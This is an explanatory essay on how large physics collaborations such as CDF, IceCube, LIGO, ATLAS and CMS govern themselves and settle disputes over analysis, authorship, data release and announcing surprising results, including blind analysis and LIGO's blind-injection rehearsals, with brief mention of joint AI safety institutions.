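# How large research collaborations settle methodological disputes, with lessons for joint AI safety efforts

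## What large research collaborations disagree about and who decides

A large research collaboration is a project that many institutions run jointly under shared written rules. Particle physics has the biggest ones. Junk and Lyons (2020) report in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* that the two main experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider each have more than 3,000 physicists. Genomics, neuroscience and climate science also have large projects. Members of these collaborations disagree about how to analyse data, who should sign a paper, when outsiders may see the data and what to work on next, and most collaborations have written down how they will decide. Governments and AI companies have recently begun to test AI models together, and some researchers have proposed joint institutions for AI safety. The experience of the older fields is relevant to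 these new projects.

CDF, a collaboration of about 600 physicists, ran one of the two big detectors at the Tevatron, a collider at Fermilab near Chicago. In July 2008 some of its members told their colleagues that the detector had recorded too many muons, heavy relatives of the electron, that seemed to start outside the narrow pipe in which the beams collided. The team could find no fault in the detector and no known process that accounted for these events, which it called ghosts. Physics World's *Fermilab ‘ghosts’ hint at new particles* (2008) reported that internal reviewers made the team cut some of its wording about what the events might mean. When the paper went online at the end of October, almost a third of CDF's members, including some entire university groups, had kept their names off it, many because they wanted more checks first. Almost at once the analysis leader, Paulo Giromini,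 and six colleagues released a separate paper that proposed three new particles to explain the muons. Physicists on D0, the Tevatron's other big detector, agreed to look for the same effect.

Nobody knew at that point who was right, and CDF still had to decide whether to publish, in what words and over whose signatures.

### Four kinds of dispute

Disputes over methods are about which analysis is right. In 1995 the LSND experiment at Los Alamos reported signs that one type of neutrino was turning into another. One member, Hill, analysed the experiment's data and found no such evidence. Hill published alone, in *Results from the LSND Neutrino Oscillation Search*, thanking the colleagues with whom "most of this work was done".

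Collaborations disagree about who signs a paper and in what order. Physics collaborations usually settle the order by listing everyone alphabetically, but they still have to decide who qualifies. At LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves, the bylaws of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2024) require an author to give the project at least half of their research effort and at least seven hours a week. At CDF, the dispute instead involved members who qualified for authorship but did not want to be listed on the paper.

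Disputes over data release concern who may see what, and when. The IceCube Collaboration (2019), which runs a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole, notes in its governance document that particle physicists customarily keep data for members, while astronomers readily make them public. IceCube plans a compromise, releasing its neutrino data two to three years after each run. Drafts and internal slides also cause trouble. A CDF member, writing on the site Science 2.0 in 2009, recalled that colleagues had left copies of the ghost paper in their public web folders before its release. When two outside theorists predicted a similar signal three weeks before the paper appeared, he publicly accused them of having heard about it. He later withdrew the accusation and apologised.

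The fourth kind of disagreement is over priorities, meaning what gets money and instrument time. At LIGO, a Program Committee drafts the scientific programme, and the council of member groups approves it by majority vote. The Human Brain Project, a European programme, by contrast faced a revolt by neuroscientists over what it should study.

The psychologist Jay Van Bavel, who has helped run studies with hundreds of co-authors, writes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Four Insights to Guide Big-Team Science Projects* that conflicts over design, analysis, authorship and dissemination arose in every one of them. His list doesn't include conflicts over priorities, probably because volunteers who join a single study already know what it will investigate. One kind of conflict can also turn into another. A physicist who cannot win an argument about method can still refuse to sign the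 paper, which turns the dispute into one about authorship.

### Who decides, and under what documents

IceCube had fifty member institutions at the end of 2018, and its governance document covers nearly all the usual procedures. Each institution signs a memorandum of understanding, which states the people, money and work it will contribute, and renews it every year. *Particle Physics in International Collaboration* describes such memoranda as promises of "best endeavours" on which nobody could sue, with loss of reputation as the penalty for failure. At IceCube, the other members can also vote to declare an institution dormant if it fails to update its memorandum twice in a row, and a year later its physicists normally come off the author list.

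The collaboration board, where member institutions have seats and votes, makes policy on scientific goals, membership, data access and publication. It tries to reach a consensus before holding a formal vote. At IceCube the chair calls for a show of hands to see whether consensus exists. If it does not, or if any board member asks, a formal vote follows by email within a week. Each institution's vote is weighted by the square root of its number of PhD physicists, rounded to the nearest whole number, so a group of 36 has a weight of 6, three times that of a group of 4. LIGO gives large groups relatively more voting power, with one council seat for every five full-time workers' worth of effort, rounded up. Both collaborations require a two-thirds vote to admit a new group or expel a member.

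The spokesperson is a collaboration's elected scientific leader and acts when members can't settle an argument. All of IceCube's PhD physicists vote for their spokesperson, while LIGO's council elects its spokesperson. Both serve two-year terms. IceCube's spokesperson breaks tied votes on the board. LIGO's has explicit authority to "resolve differences and deadlocks" on any issue, and two thirds of the council can remove a spokesperson who misuses it.

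Working groups, each with its own topic or type of signal, do the research. Each result then goes through internal review by members who did not produce it before it leaves the collaboration. IceCube requires analysts to get approval three times: before they run a method on the data samples, before they show a preliminary result at a conference, and before they publish. For the first approval, at least two reviewers follow the method through the working group and a weekly call that is open to everyone, and colleagues have at least two weeks to object. For a paper, a small panel with at least one member from outside the working group reads the draft, and then the whole collaboration has two weeks to comment. A publication committee oversees this last stage, and its chair and the spokesperson together decide whether to submit. If a source in the sky suddenly flares, the spokesperson or the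 analysis coordinator may shorten the review.

IceCube's rules also cover independent publication, the route Giromini and his six colleagues took. Members who write about IceCube on their own must send the manuscript to the publication committee at least a week before releasing it, and the board can punish those who release it without approval.

Some people outside the collaboration also influence its decisions. An outside advisory board gives its leaders an independent opinion on plans, as the Program Advisory Committee does for LIGO. Funders can make decisions as well as advise. IceCube's funding agencies, from Belgium, Germany, Sweden and the United States, meet as a group and try to reach consensus on matters such as data sharing and new members. The US National Science Foundation makes the final decision on matters concerning the running of the detector.

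### Sigma, and what it leaves out

Physicists state the strength of a result in sigma, a measure of how far it lies from what chance alone would give. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) gives a first approximation, which is the size of the signal divided by the uncertainty in the background (the events that known processes produce anyway). If those processes are expected to produce 100 events, the count will vary randomly by about the square root of 100, so one sigma is 10 events. A count of 130 is a three-sigma result, which chance would produce about once in 740 tries, and a count of 150 is a five-sigma result, which chance would produce about once in 3.5 million. By convention, as *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) explains, physicists use "evidence for" at three sigma and "discovery" at five. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, adds that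 journals are very reluctant to print "discovery" for anything less.

A colleague might object that the figure of 100 is itself uncertain by 10. The two uncertainties combine to about 14 (the square root of 10² + 10²), which lowers the significance of the same 150 events to 3.5 sigma. Much methodological argument in physics is about how large an uncertainty to allow for. LSND's final count was an excess of 87.9 events, with a statistical uncertainty of 22.4 and a further 6.0 for possible errors in the apparatus and the assumptions. That comes to 3.8 sigma, which counts as "evidence" but was not enough to settle the dispute.

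Junk and Lyons connect the five-sigma threshold to the long author lists. Thousands of people who built the experiment but had no part in a given analysis do not want their work to support a claim that later proves wrong. Rival collaborations also need to share a threshold, or the credit would go to whoever had the lowest standards. But five sigma only rules out chance, and an error that nobody has allowed for can produce a false result of any statistical strength. CDF had some 70,000 events with more muons than expected, too many to attribute to chance. Its members disagreed about whether to trust the detector close to the beam pipe and whether known processes could explain the events.

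### Fixing the method before the answer

In a blind analysis, physicists fix their method before anyone can see the answer it gives. They might have a computer add a secret number to the result, or keep the part of the data where a signal would appear hidden until the end. This is necessary because, as *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes, researchers whose result disagrees with accepted theory look for mistakes, usually find one, and keep looking until the disagreement is gone. They then stop, though other mistakes may remain.

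Blind analysis entered particle physics through a dispute. Luis Alvarez noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks had corrected its raw data in several ways and had chosen which runs to accept, and he suggested that it work blind. The group published no further results on free quarks, according to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016). BaBar, a later collaboration, had reservations at first but then made the method standard. According to *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, BaBar's reviewers often examined an analysis and had it changed while the result was still hidden. This is the main attraction for a divided collaboration, because its members can argue about a method without knowing how it will affect the result.

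Blinding usually makes an analysis take longer, and it has limits. Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, argues that physicists apply it inconsistently and often fail to describe how blind their analyses were. He also thinks the traditional form cannot work for many searches at the Large Hadron Collider, where the data are now more precise than anyone's understanding of the background. If so, analysts there may have to look at the data to learn what the background is.

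Preregistration does a similar job in public. Researchers deposit a dated record of their predictions and analysis plans before they collect or examine the data. In a stricter version, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper in principle before data collection starts. *How to build up big team science* (Baumgartner et al., 2023) recommends registered reports to large psychology projects, partly because they lower the risk for the many laboratories that contribute work.

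Separate teams that analyze the same data independently can catch mistakes that one team would miss. But having several results also tempts a collaboration to publish the most exciting one. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* recommends that the collaboration decide how to present its result before seeing any of the numbers.

### Settling a dispute and containing it

A collaboration settles a dispute when it finds out who is right. Until then, it can contain the dispute by staying together while nobody knows. Votes can only contain a dispute. A majority of CDF could have decided whether to release the ghost paper, but a vote could not have shown where the muons came from.

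In the meantime, dissenters can take their names off the paper, a right that IceCube grants on request and "without prejudice". They can also use recorded dissent, putting their objection on the public record beside the claim. The Particle Data Group's *Other neutrino mixing results*, part of the field's standard reference listings, lists Hill's analysis alongside LSND's own, with a note that he disagreed with the rest of the collaboration. The journal that published the ghost paper treated it similarly. In *Comments and Reply on “Study of multi-muon events”*, Bethke (2010) printed comments on the paper together with a reply, and conceded in the abstract that authors and referees sometimes cannot resolve their differences "despite all efforts".

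Settling LSND's claim has taken far longer. Physics Today's *New result contradicts troubling old evidence of neutrino oscillation at small distances* (2007) described Fermilab's MiniBooNE experiment as a way to confirm or refute the claim, but MiniBooNE produced an anomaly of its own. It took until 2025 for another Fermilab experiment, MicroBooNE, to exclude at 95% confidence the favoured explanation for both anomalies, a single extra type of neutrino that is not affected by the weak nuclear force (*Search for Light Sterile Neutrinos With Two Neutrino Beams at MicroBooNE*, 2025). The cause of LSND's excess is still unknown. *Neutrino Anomalies and Tensions* (2026) reports that JSNS², an experiment that repeats LSND's measurement more directly, has seen two events where it expected 2.3 from background. An LSND-type signal would have added only about one more event, so the result can't yet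 confirm or rule out such a signal.

The dispute over ghost muons never got even that far. Williams (2009), in *Search for Excess Dimuon Production in the Radial Region*, reported that D0 saw no significant excess: 0.4% of its muon pairs included a muon produced well away from the collision point, and the uncertainty was larger than that figure. The CDF member on Science 2.0 doubted that this was conclusive, because D0's tracking quickly lost efficiency for the particles in dispute, which did not point back to the collision. CDF recounted in *Improved determination of the sample composition of dimuon events* (2011) and classed 153,991 of about 743,000 muon pairs, or roughly a fifth, as ghosts. The gap between the two results is too wide for chance and suggests that the two detectors were not counting the same thing. Later that year, *An additional study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄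 collisions* (2011) still described a small but significant fraction of the ghost events as difficult to explain.

CDF nevertheless avoided fragmentation. Fragmentation here means that members leave, a rival project grows out of the dispute, funders withdraw, or leaders lose their posts. It does not include names missing from a single paper or experiments that already ran side by side, such as CDF and D0. Some collaborations have written rules that put departing groups at a disadvantage. A group that leaves LIGO must hand over its code and results, finished or not, and may not use any unpublished data it had access to as a member. If the group leaves voluntarily, its members keep the right to sign papers for a time, but members expelled by the council lose it. LIGO has since revised its expulsion policy in version 24 of its bylaws (2025).

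## ATLAS and CMS: internal review, shared authorship and two rival experiments

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has two big general-purpose detectors, as Fermilab's Tevatron did. ATLAS and CMS sit at different points on its 27-kilometre ring. Each records almost everything that flies out of a collision, so physicists can use it to search for many kinds of particle. A separate collaboration built each detector, runs it and analyses its data.

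Grannis and Montgomery (2023), in *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider*, count two or more general-purpose experiments at nearly every large collider since about 1980. Using different designs reduces the risk that one technology underperforms. Each team can check the other's claims, and the two can pool their data when neither has enough alone. Grannis and Montgomery were not neutral, since both worked on D0 and were arguing for a second detector at a collider planned for Brookhaven, though they do include a result that D0 had to disown.

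### Four designs, money for two

In March 1992 four groups presented detector designs at a conference in Evian, France. Two wanted toroidal (ring-shaped) magnets and two wanted a large solenoid, a coil-shaped magnet. CERN Courier's *Towards a Higgs boson* (2013) says everyone understood there would be money for only two detectors, although nobody had put this in writing. In June, Europhysics News (1992) reported that the toroid groups, ASCOT and EAGLE, had agreed to submit a joint proposal, and it expected the solenoid groups to do the same.

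A fixed limit on money pushed the two rival toroid groups to compromise and merge into ATLAS. The solenoid groups did not merge and submitted rival proposals, so the choice fell to the LHC Committee, a panel of independent experts from many countries. Its referees met the teams in seven rounds of what CERN Courier calls "intense encounters". In June 1993 the committee provisionally recommended ATLAS and, of the two solenoid proposals, CMS.

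The ATLAS and CMS detectors differ in design, including their magnets and how they measure photons. ATLAS uses liquid argon and lead, while CMS uses crystals that give off light, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to appear in the other.

### Who pays and who votes

CERN owns the collider but not the experiments, which people who call for a "CERN for AI" sometimes overlook. Wells (2024) explains in *Governance of CERN and the Large Experiments* that CERN's member states pay for the accelerator, while universities and laboratories build and run the detectors with money from their own funding agencies. CERN can refuse to host an experiment, but it does not choose an experiment's leader. Its Research Board, chaired by the director-general, approves or rejects each experiment on the advice of a committee, which then checks the progress of approved experiments against milestones. The CERN Council,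 with two delegates from each member state, makes the final decision through the budget plan.

*How do Large Collaborations Work?* (Nordberg, 2022) compares building ATLAS to a potluck party. Each institute promises certain parts in its memorandum of understanding, and a common fund pays for whatever nobody has promised. Nordberg writes that managers who don't control the money "can't dictate". They try to keep everyone on board, break a problem into smaller ones and have working groups propose solutions. They leave hard decisions as late as the schedule allows, which gives competing technologies more time to prove themselves.

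Every full member institution of ATLAS has one vote on the collaboration board, whereas IceCube gives larger groups more weight. According to ATLAS's *Collaboration membership*, institutions pay about 10,000 Swiss francs a year for each author with a doctorate and nothing for students, and they must also share the work of running the detector. CMS gives an institution its own vote only if it pays such fees for at least three physicists. Smaller institutions share a representative.

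Under the CMS constitution (CMS, 2015), if the board cannot reach consensus, it sets a date for a decision, circulates the arguments in writing and votes at a later meeting if there is still no consensus. The option with the most votes normally wins, but expelling an institute takes two thirds of the votes, as does amending the constitution without consensus.

The ATLAS and CMS boards each elect their experiment's spokesperson. The ATLAS spokesperson serves two years and can be re-elected once, according to ATLAS's *The Collaboration*. People do move between the experiments. Anadi Canepa, whom CMS lists as its spokesperson for 2026 to 2028, began on CDF and joined ATLAS in 2008.

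Most of the 30 ATLAS members Merz and Sorgner interviewed for *Organizational complexity in big science* (2022) called the collaboration bureaucratic. Sociologists used to describe particle physics collaborations as informal and almost free of hierarchy. One senior scientist recalled that earlier experiments chose a coordinator by exchanging opinions and then voting, whereas ATLAS has a search committee, a shortlist and a proper election, "just like in parliament".

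Merz and Sorgner identify three ways in which ATLAS copes with its size. Segmentation leaves the collider to CERN, which removes one source of dispute within the collaboration. Bureaucracy replaces informal agreement with committees and written procedures, which also protects members who lack good connections. Standards let groups compare and combine their work. But each remedy creates new work. For example, ATLAS ranks possible conference speakers by a formula and regularly finds that nobody eligible wants to go, so someone has to ask the management for an exception. The study rests on interviews at one collaboration, so it cannot show whether a less formal ATLAS would have had more or fewer disputes.

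### How a paper gets out

Suppose some members of ATLAS want to publish a search for a new particle. Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues (2020), in *A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication*, describe the stages that follow:

1. The analysts register their project with a working group and state its goals, which need approval. The chair of the publication committee appoints an editorial board to review the work.
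2. The analysts write a draft and supporting notes. The editorial board examines the analysis and decides whether it is worth publishing in the proposed form.
3. The draft goes to the whole collaboration for comment. Just before this, ATLAS draws up the list of people who qualify as authors on that date.
4. An approval meeting discusses the comments from the collaboration and the editorial board.
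5. A second draft goes to everyone, and a closure meeting then ends the editing.
6. The chair of the publication committee signs off the paper. The spokesperson, who is ultimately responsible for the quality of ATLAS's results, or a delegate makes the final check.
7. ATLAS's physics office posts the paper online and sends it to a journal. The analysts and the editorial board answer the journal's referees together.

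At CMS, the physics coordinators approve the result and the publications committee approves the paper. Both appoint the review committee that links the two approvals. If authors and reviewers cannot agree, the publications committee decides and reports to the collaboration board. In extraordinary cases, the constitution allows the board's chair and the spokesperson to tell a journal that CMS does not endorse a paper submitted there.

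So much checking favours familiar methods. A PhD student told Merz and Sorgner about writing an algorithm that gave results almost twice as good as the standard tool's, but being told it was too complicated to become the standard. Coordinators have to weigh a better result against the months it takes to test a new tool. In response to a European working group's questions about how collaborations recognise individuals, ATLAS (2020) conceded that long approvals for unusual methods may discourage innovation, and that a paper can take longer than a student's or postdoc's stay in the collaboration. Students are allowed to include their own unpublished results in their theses, but without ATLAS's endorsement.

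### Finding the Higgs boson

The teams had designed both detectors largely to search for the Higgs boson. It was the last missing particle of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. A Higgs boson decays almost at once, and its two clearest signs were a pair of photons and a pair of Z bosons, heavy particles that decay in turn. If analysts combine the photons' energies correctly, the pairs from Higgs bosons cluster around one mass and form a bump on a smooth background.

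In December 2011 ATLAS and CMS both reported weak excesses near 125 GeV (a proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV). Analysts then knew where to expect a signal, so CMS analysed its 2012 data blind, hiding the signal region until it had formally approved its methods.

On 4 July 2012 each collaboration announced an excess of about five sigma near 125 GeV. Rolf Heuer, then CERN's director-general, told the audience, "I think we have it." The earlier hint made the new data a fair test, because both teams were looking for a particle at a mass they had named in advance. Because both teams found the excess, it was also hard to attribute it to a fault in one detector. Grannis and Montgomery describe how pooled data from CDF and D0 showed an excess of about three sigma at 125 GeV, mainly in decays to bottom quarks, which the LHC's discovery had not relied on.

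### The bump at 750 GeV

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported an excess of photon pairs at around 750 GeV. No accepted theory predicted a particle there, and nobody had singled out that mass in advance.

*Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV with the ATLAS detector* (2016) put the local significance of the excess at 3.9 sigma, which means that chance alone would produce an excess this large at this exact mass and width about once in 21,000 tries. But ATLAS had searched a wide range of masses and widths, and chance could have produced a bump at any of them. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and the global significance accounts for it.

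To find the global figure, ATLAS simulated many experiments containing only background, with no new particle, and searched every mass and width in each for the largest excess, as it had in the real data. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) describes this procedure, which gave 2.1 sigma, meaning that about one simulated experiment in 56 had an excess at least as significant as the real one somewhere in its range. Searching in many places had made a false alarm about 370 times more likely (21,000 divided by 56).

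| | Local significance | Chance at that mass and width | Global significance | Chance anywhere in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2015 data | 3.9 sigma | 1 in 21,000 | 2.1 sigma | 1 in 56 |
| CMS, 2015 and earlier data | 3.4 sigma | 1 in 3,000 | 1.6 sigma | 1 in 18 |

Even the global figure makes the excess look more significant than it is, because it accounts only for the places searched in one analysis. Each collaboration runs many others, and a surprising bump in any of them would have attracted attention. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* describes a full correction as hard or impossible to calculate.

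Many theorists were less cautious. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) combined the two experiments' results, found a significance of more than three sigma after allowing for the look-elsewhere effect, and called this "strong evidence for new physics". The reasoning was respectable, because if ATLAS's excess sets the mass, CMS needs to look only there, and its local significance needs little discount. Combining the local 2.6 sigma in CMS's 2015 data with ATLAS's global 2.1 gives about 3.3 (the square root of 2.1² + 2.6²), or odds of about 1 in 2,000 that chance alone would produce so large an excess.

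The two excesses did not match as well as that sum assumes. ATLAS's data best fitted a particle whose mass was spread over about 45 GeV. CMS's combined data best fitted a narrow particle, with a spread of about 0.1 GeV according to the figures in *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015). That paper, also by theorists, opened by saying that the experiments had announced "the observation of a new resonance", although neither had claimed a discovery. ATLAS's own paper reported only a deviation from the expected background.

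After the LHC resumed in 2016, ATLAS soon collected 12.2 inverse femtobarns of data (a measure of the number of collisions), adding to the 3.2 from 2015. *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) reported no significant excess in the new data, and CMS found none in its own. An updated analysis had reduced ATLAS's 2015 excess to 3.4 sigma and moved it to 730 GeV. A real signal grows in proportion to the data, while chance variation grows only as the square root, so a particle responsible for that excess should have appeared in ATLAS's 2016 data at between six and seven sigma (3.4 times the square root of 12.2/3.2).

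CMS's main contribution in December 2015 was to make a false alarm more believable. With so many searches under way, two independent experiments will sometimes have a fluctuation in the same place. More data removed the bump, and either collaboration could have ruled it out alone. A second detector is most useful against errors that more data would not fix, such as an equipment fault like the loose cable behind the OPERA experiment's faster-than-light neutrinos.

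### What the second detector caught at the Tevatron

In 2011 CDF saw a bump at 144 GeV in pairs of jets (sprays of particles), possibly from a new particle, at a little over three sigma. D0 copied the analysis closely and found no bump. Grannis and Montgomery put the likelihood of such a particle, given D0's data, at less than 1 in 100,000.

D0 had its own failure in 2008, when it announced a heavy relative of the proton, the Omega-b, with a mass of 6,165 MeV (thousandths of a GeV). A year later CDF found what was supposed to be the same particle at 6,054 MeV. The uncertainties were below 20 and 10 MeV, so the gap of 111 MeV was about five times their combined uncertainty. A third experiment, LHCb at CERN, later agreed with CDF. D0 looked at new data, could not find its signal, and issued a note saying that it had found no mistake but that physicists should disregard its result.

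Competition can also speed up publication. Physicists expected CDF, with its better tracking, to be the first to measure how fast the B-sub-s meson turns into its antiparticle. D0 published rough limits first, and CDF soon followed with a far more precise figure. Grannis and Montgomery think D0's paper prompted CDF to finish. This is plausible, though CDF's physicists might disagree.

In other cases a second detector did not settle the question. D0 reported a particle made of four different quarks at 6.7 sigma. Four other experiments, including CDF, found no sign of it. But D0 detected muons at angles that CDF covered less well, and the D0 and CDF results differ by only about two sigma. D0 also found an imbalance between positive and negative muon pairs at 3.9 sigma. D0 could reverse its magnets to cancel out false effects, and CDF had no equivalent way to check. Detectors with different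 designs are less likely to share a fault, but those differences can also leave one team unable to repeat the other's measurement.

A disagreement over the mass of the W boson began in 2022, when CDF published the most precise value yet, which was several sigma away from earlier measurements, including CDF's own. In 2024, CMS reported a similarly precise value that agreed with the older ones and with the Standard Model. CDF's result now looks isolated, although nobody has identified an error in it.

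### Papers with thousands of authors

Each ATLAS paper based on collision data lists about 3,000 authors alphabetically, without singling out the people who did the analysis. Newcomers to ATLAS must complete a qualification task before they can sign. ATLAS also gives credits for shifts, software maintenance and similar duties, and each institute owes credits in proportion to its number of authors. CMS groups its authors by institution and lists them alphabetically within each group. To qualify for authorship under the CMS constitution, a person needs a year's membership and must devote a significant share of their working time to the experiment, and their institute must pay its fees and do its part of the routine work. CMS members can take their names off a paper by telling the chair of the authorship committee.

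When ATLAS and CMS combined their measurements of the Higgs boson's mass in 2015, the paper had more than 5,000 authors. Names and institutions took up 24 of its 33 pages.

The obvious complaint about shared authorship is that individual credit disappears. Universities hire and promote individuals, and a committee cannot tell from 3,000 names who had the idea. It relies instead on reference letters and reputation, which favours people with well-connected supervisors. In 2020 ATLAS agreed that this was a real problem and that much remained to be done about it, but defended the full list. A result depends on people who built the detector, calibrated it and wrote its software, often years earlier, and a short list would usually credit only those who did the last step.

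In 2019 ATLAS considered a limited exception that would have let small groups sign technical papers based on its simulations. After four months the group studying the idea advised against it. It warned that members might turn to quick projects and neglect slow calibration work that everyone depends on, and that deciding who should sign each paper could cause quarrels. ATLAS recognizes members in other ways, such as prizes and conference talks, and keeps its reconstruction software public so that contributors can show employers their code.

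These replies make a good case for listing the detector builders but are weaker on how an outsider can find out who did the analysis. ATLAS has that information in the internal notes behind each paper, but it opposes publishing them, partly because it fears analysts would then get more credit than technical staff. A public statement of who did what, covering calibration and software as well as analysis, would seem to address both concerns, though someone would have to settle the wording for thousands of people.

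### The Russian institutes

The author list became a political problem after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Some members of the LHC collaborations, including Ukrainians, did not want to be listed on papers with Russian institutes, some of whose heads had publicly supported the war. Others thought it wrong to take credit away from colleagues who had helped build the detectors and had no say in the invasion.

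The usual procedures offered little help. Internal review didn't apply because nobody disputed the physics. Members could withdraw their own names, but they were objecting to somebody else's institution. CMS's rules also place every author under a member institution, which made it difficult to list a person without their institute.

The collaborations kept finishing papers and posting them online without author lists, but journal publication stalled for most of a year. Early in 2023 they agreed on a compromise. Physicists at Russian and Belarusian institutes kept their names on the papers, but a note replaced the name of their institute, saying only that they were affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN. Journal publication then resumed.

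The compromise left open whether the institutes should remain in the collaborations. CERN's member states decided that through the Council, which let the cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024 but kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow.

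## LIGO and OPERA: deciding when a surprising result may be announced

ATLAS and CMS could check each other's surprising results. Physicists searching for gravitational waves had no independent rival, because they needed all their large detectors to make one convincing detection. LIGO instead held rehearsals in 2007 and 2010, in which a few members secretly added false signals to the data and everyone else had to decide whether to announce a discovery.

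Gravitational waves are ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. LIGO looks for them with two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. Each detector bounces laser light between mirrors along two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by about a thousandth of the diameter of a proton. Storms, earthquakes and power surges can cause similar signals, which physicists call glitches. Virgo, a French and Italian project, runs a similar detector near Pisa.

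The sociologist Harry Collins has followed gravitational-wave research since 1972. In *Gravity's Ghost* (2011), he recalls about half a dozen claims of detection that other physicists rejected, starting with those of the field's pioneer, Joseph Weber. Weber never changed his mind, but by about 1975 nobody else believed his claims.

LIGO's members also knew how hard it was to make up rules after seeing the data. In 2004 they found a strong signal, then learned that an aeroplane had been flying over the site. Their written procedures did not mention aeroplanes, and they argued heatedly about whether they could remove the event. *The ghost in the machine*, a Physics World review of Collins's book, reports his conclusion that a decision to publish a detection comes down to a vote.

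### Secret signals

In a blind injection, a few people secretly nudge a detector's mirrors with a magnetic field to imitate a gravitational wave. Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two LIGO physicists, describe the rules in the Nautilus article *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. About five people knew the secret, and even most senior managers did not. The injectors left a record in data channels that their colleagues had promised not to open. Everyone knew there might be several injections, one or none, so nobody could dismiss a signal as a test.

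Kanner and Weinstein think this uncertainty reduced bias. It forced physicists who doubted that the detectors were good enough to consider that the signal might be genuine, and those who hoped for a Nobel Prize to consider that it might be fake.

The first exercise went badly in some respects. Members argued for 18 months about a burst in the data from September 2007, which they called the Equinox Event, before they learned that it was an injection. "Some people were badly hurt, some people got very angry," Collins writes, and at the end nobody was sure whether the exercise had succeeded. The injectors had added a second signal that imitated two objects spiralling together. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), it fell in a stretch of data that the collaboration's quality rules excluded because of ground vibrations at Livingston. The analysts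 had to investigate whether the vibrations had affected the signal.

### The Big Dog

Early on 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors recorded a chirp, a signal that rises in pitch as two black holes or neutron stars (the dense remains of dead stars) spiral into each other. An automatic alert woke Kanner, then a graduate student. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed the plots by phone for half an hour, then had robotic telescopes photograph the area of sky the signal seemed to come from. That area included the constellation Canis Major, so members named the event the Big Dog.

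They spent the next six months trying to explain it away. Livingston had recorded a loud glitch nine seconds before the signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that such glitches occurred there 10 to 30 times a day. The chirp had lasted less than four seconds, so the two did not overlap, and removing the glitch from the data made no difference. Seismometers, microphones and magnetometers at the sites had picked up nothing that could account for the signal.

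The hardest question was how often noise alone would produce a signal as strong as the one detected. Requiring a signal in both detectors removes most false alarms. *Gravitational Waves* (2012) gives an example in which each detector has one glitch an hour, lasting a hundredth of a second. Two glitches would then overlap by accident about once in 20 years. Real glitches vary in strength and shape, so analysts measure the rate of accidental matches with time slides. They shift one detector's record by, say, five seconds and search again for matches. A gravitational wave crosses from one site to the other in about a hundredth of a second, so any match in the shifted data must be an accident. By repeating this with many shifts, analysts can use a few months of data to count the accidental matches in the equivalent of thousands of years.

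With 100 time shifts, the team could say only that noise would produce an event as strong as the Big Dog less than once in 23 years. They then shifted four months of data by every multiple of five seconds, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years. Five accidental matches were at least as strong as the Big Dog, a rate of one in 40,000 years. Such an event could have appeared in any of the search's six categories, so they divided the 40,000 years by six, which gave a false alarm rate of about one in 7,000 years.

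All five accidental matches, however, paired the Big Dog's own signal at Hanford with ordinary noise at Livingston. When the team left out eight seconds of data around the event, no accidental match was as strong as the Big Dog. Members disagreed about which calculation to use. If the Big Dog was a real wave, including it in the background made the detectors look noisier than they were. But if it was a rare, loud glitch at Hanford that coincided by chance with a small one at Livingston, leaving it out would discard the only evidence that Hanford produced such glitches.

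*Gravitational Waves* reports that leaving it out would lower the false alarm rate by a factor of about 100, although this estimate required extrapolating beyond the data. This would have made the claim much stronger. The collaborations had about half a year of usable data, so at a rate of one false alarm in 7,000 years, the chance of noise producing such an event during the search was about 1 in 14,000. That is about 3.8 sigma, which particle physicists would call evidence. A rate 100 times lower gives about 4.8 sigma, just short of what they would call a discovery.

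The choice of search method mattered even more. The figure of 7,000 years came from a search that compared the data with calculated chirps. LIGO and Virgo also searched for bursts of any shape, which is useful for unexpected sources but lets in more noise. Seminar slides from ICRR (2011), a Japanese research institute, give the Big Dog a false alarm rate of one in 3.27 years in the burst search. The threshold was one in eight years, so the event did not qualify as a detection in that search.

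### Wording the claim

The members eventually kept the more cautious figure of one in 7,000 years, but they still had to agree on a title for the paper. Kanner and Weinstein list "first detection", "first observation", "discovery" and "evidence for" among the options. Some of the 700 or so scientists involved wanted to wait for more events before publishing anything. Others thought that too much caution would make a strong result look weak. "First detection" was also open to dispute, because the 1993 Nobel Prize had gone to two astronomers whose observations of orbiting stars showed indirectly that gravitational waves exist. The title they agreed on, "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves from a Black Hole Binary Coalescence", included both camps' preferred words.

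Collins was present for these arguments too, and in *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog* (2013) he titled one of the chapters about the event "Twenty-Five Philosophical Decisions". LIGO's own account, *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, is more cheerful. LIGO calls the exercise "exhilarating" and says little about disagreements. The two accounts agree on the main events, but Collins was looking for conflict and, by his own admission, became involved in the arguments, while LIGO was writing for the public and its funders.

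On 14 March 2011, about 300 members met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined by video. A separate detection committee had already checked the work. The members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce, and opened champagne. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then took out an envelope he had carried for six months and told them that the Big Dog was an injection.

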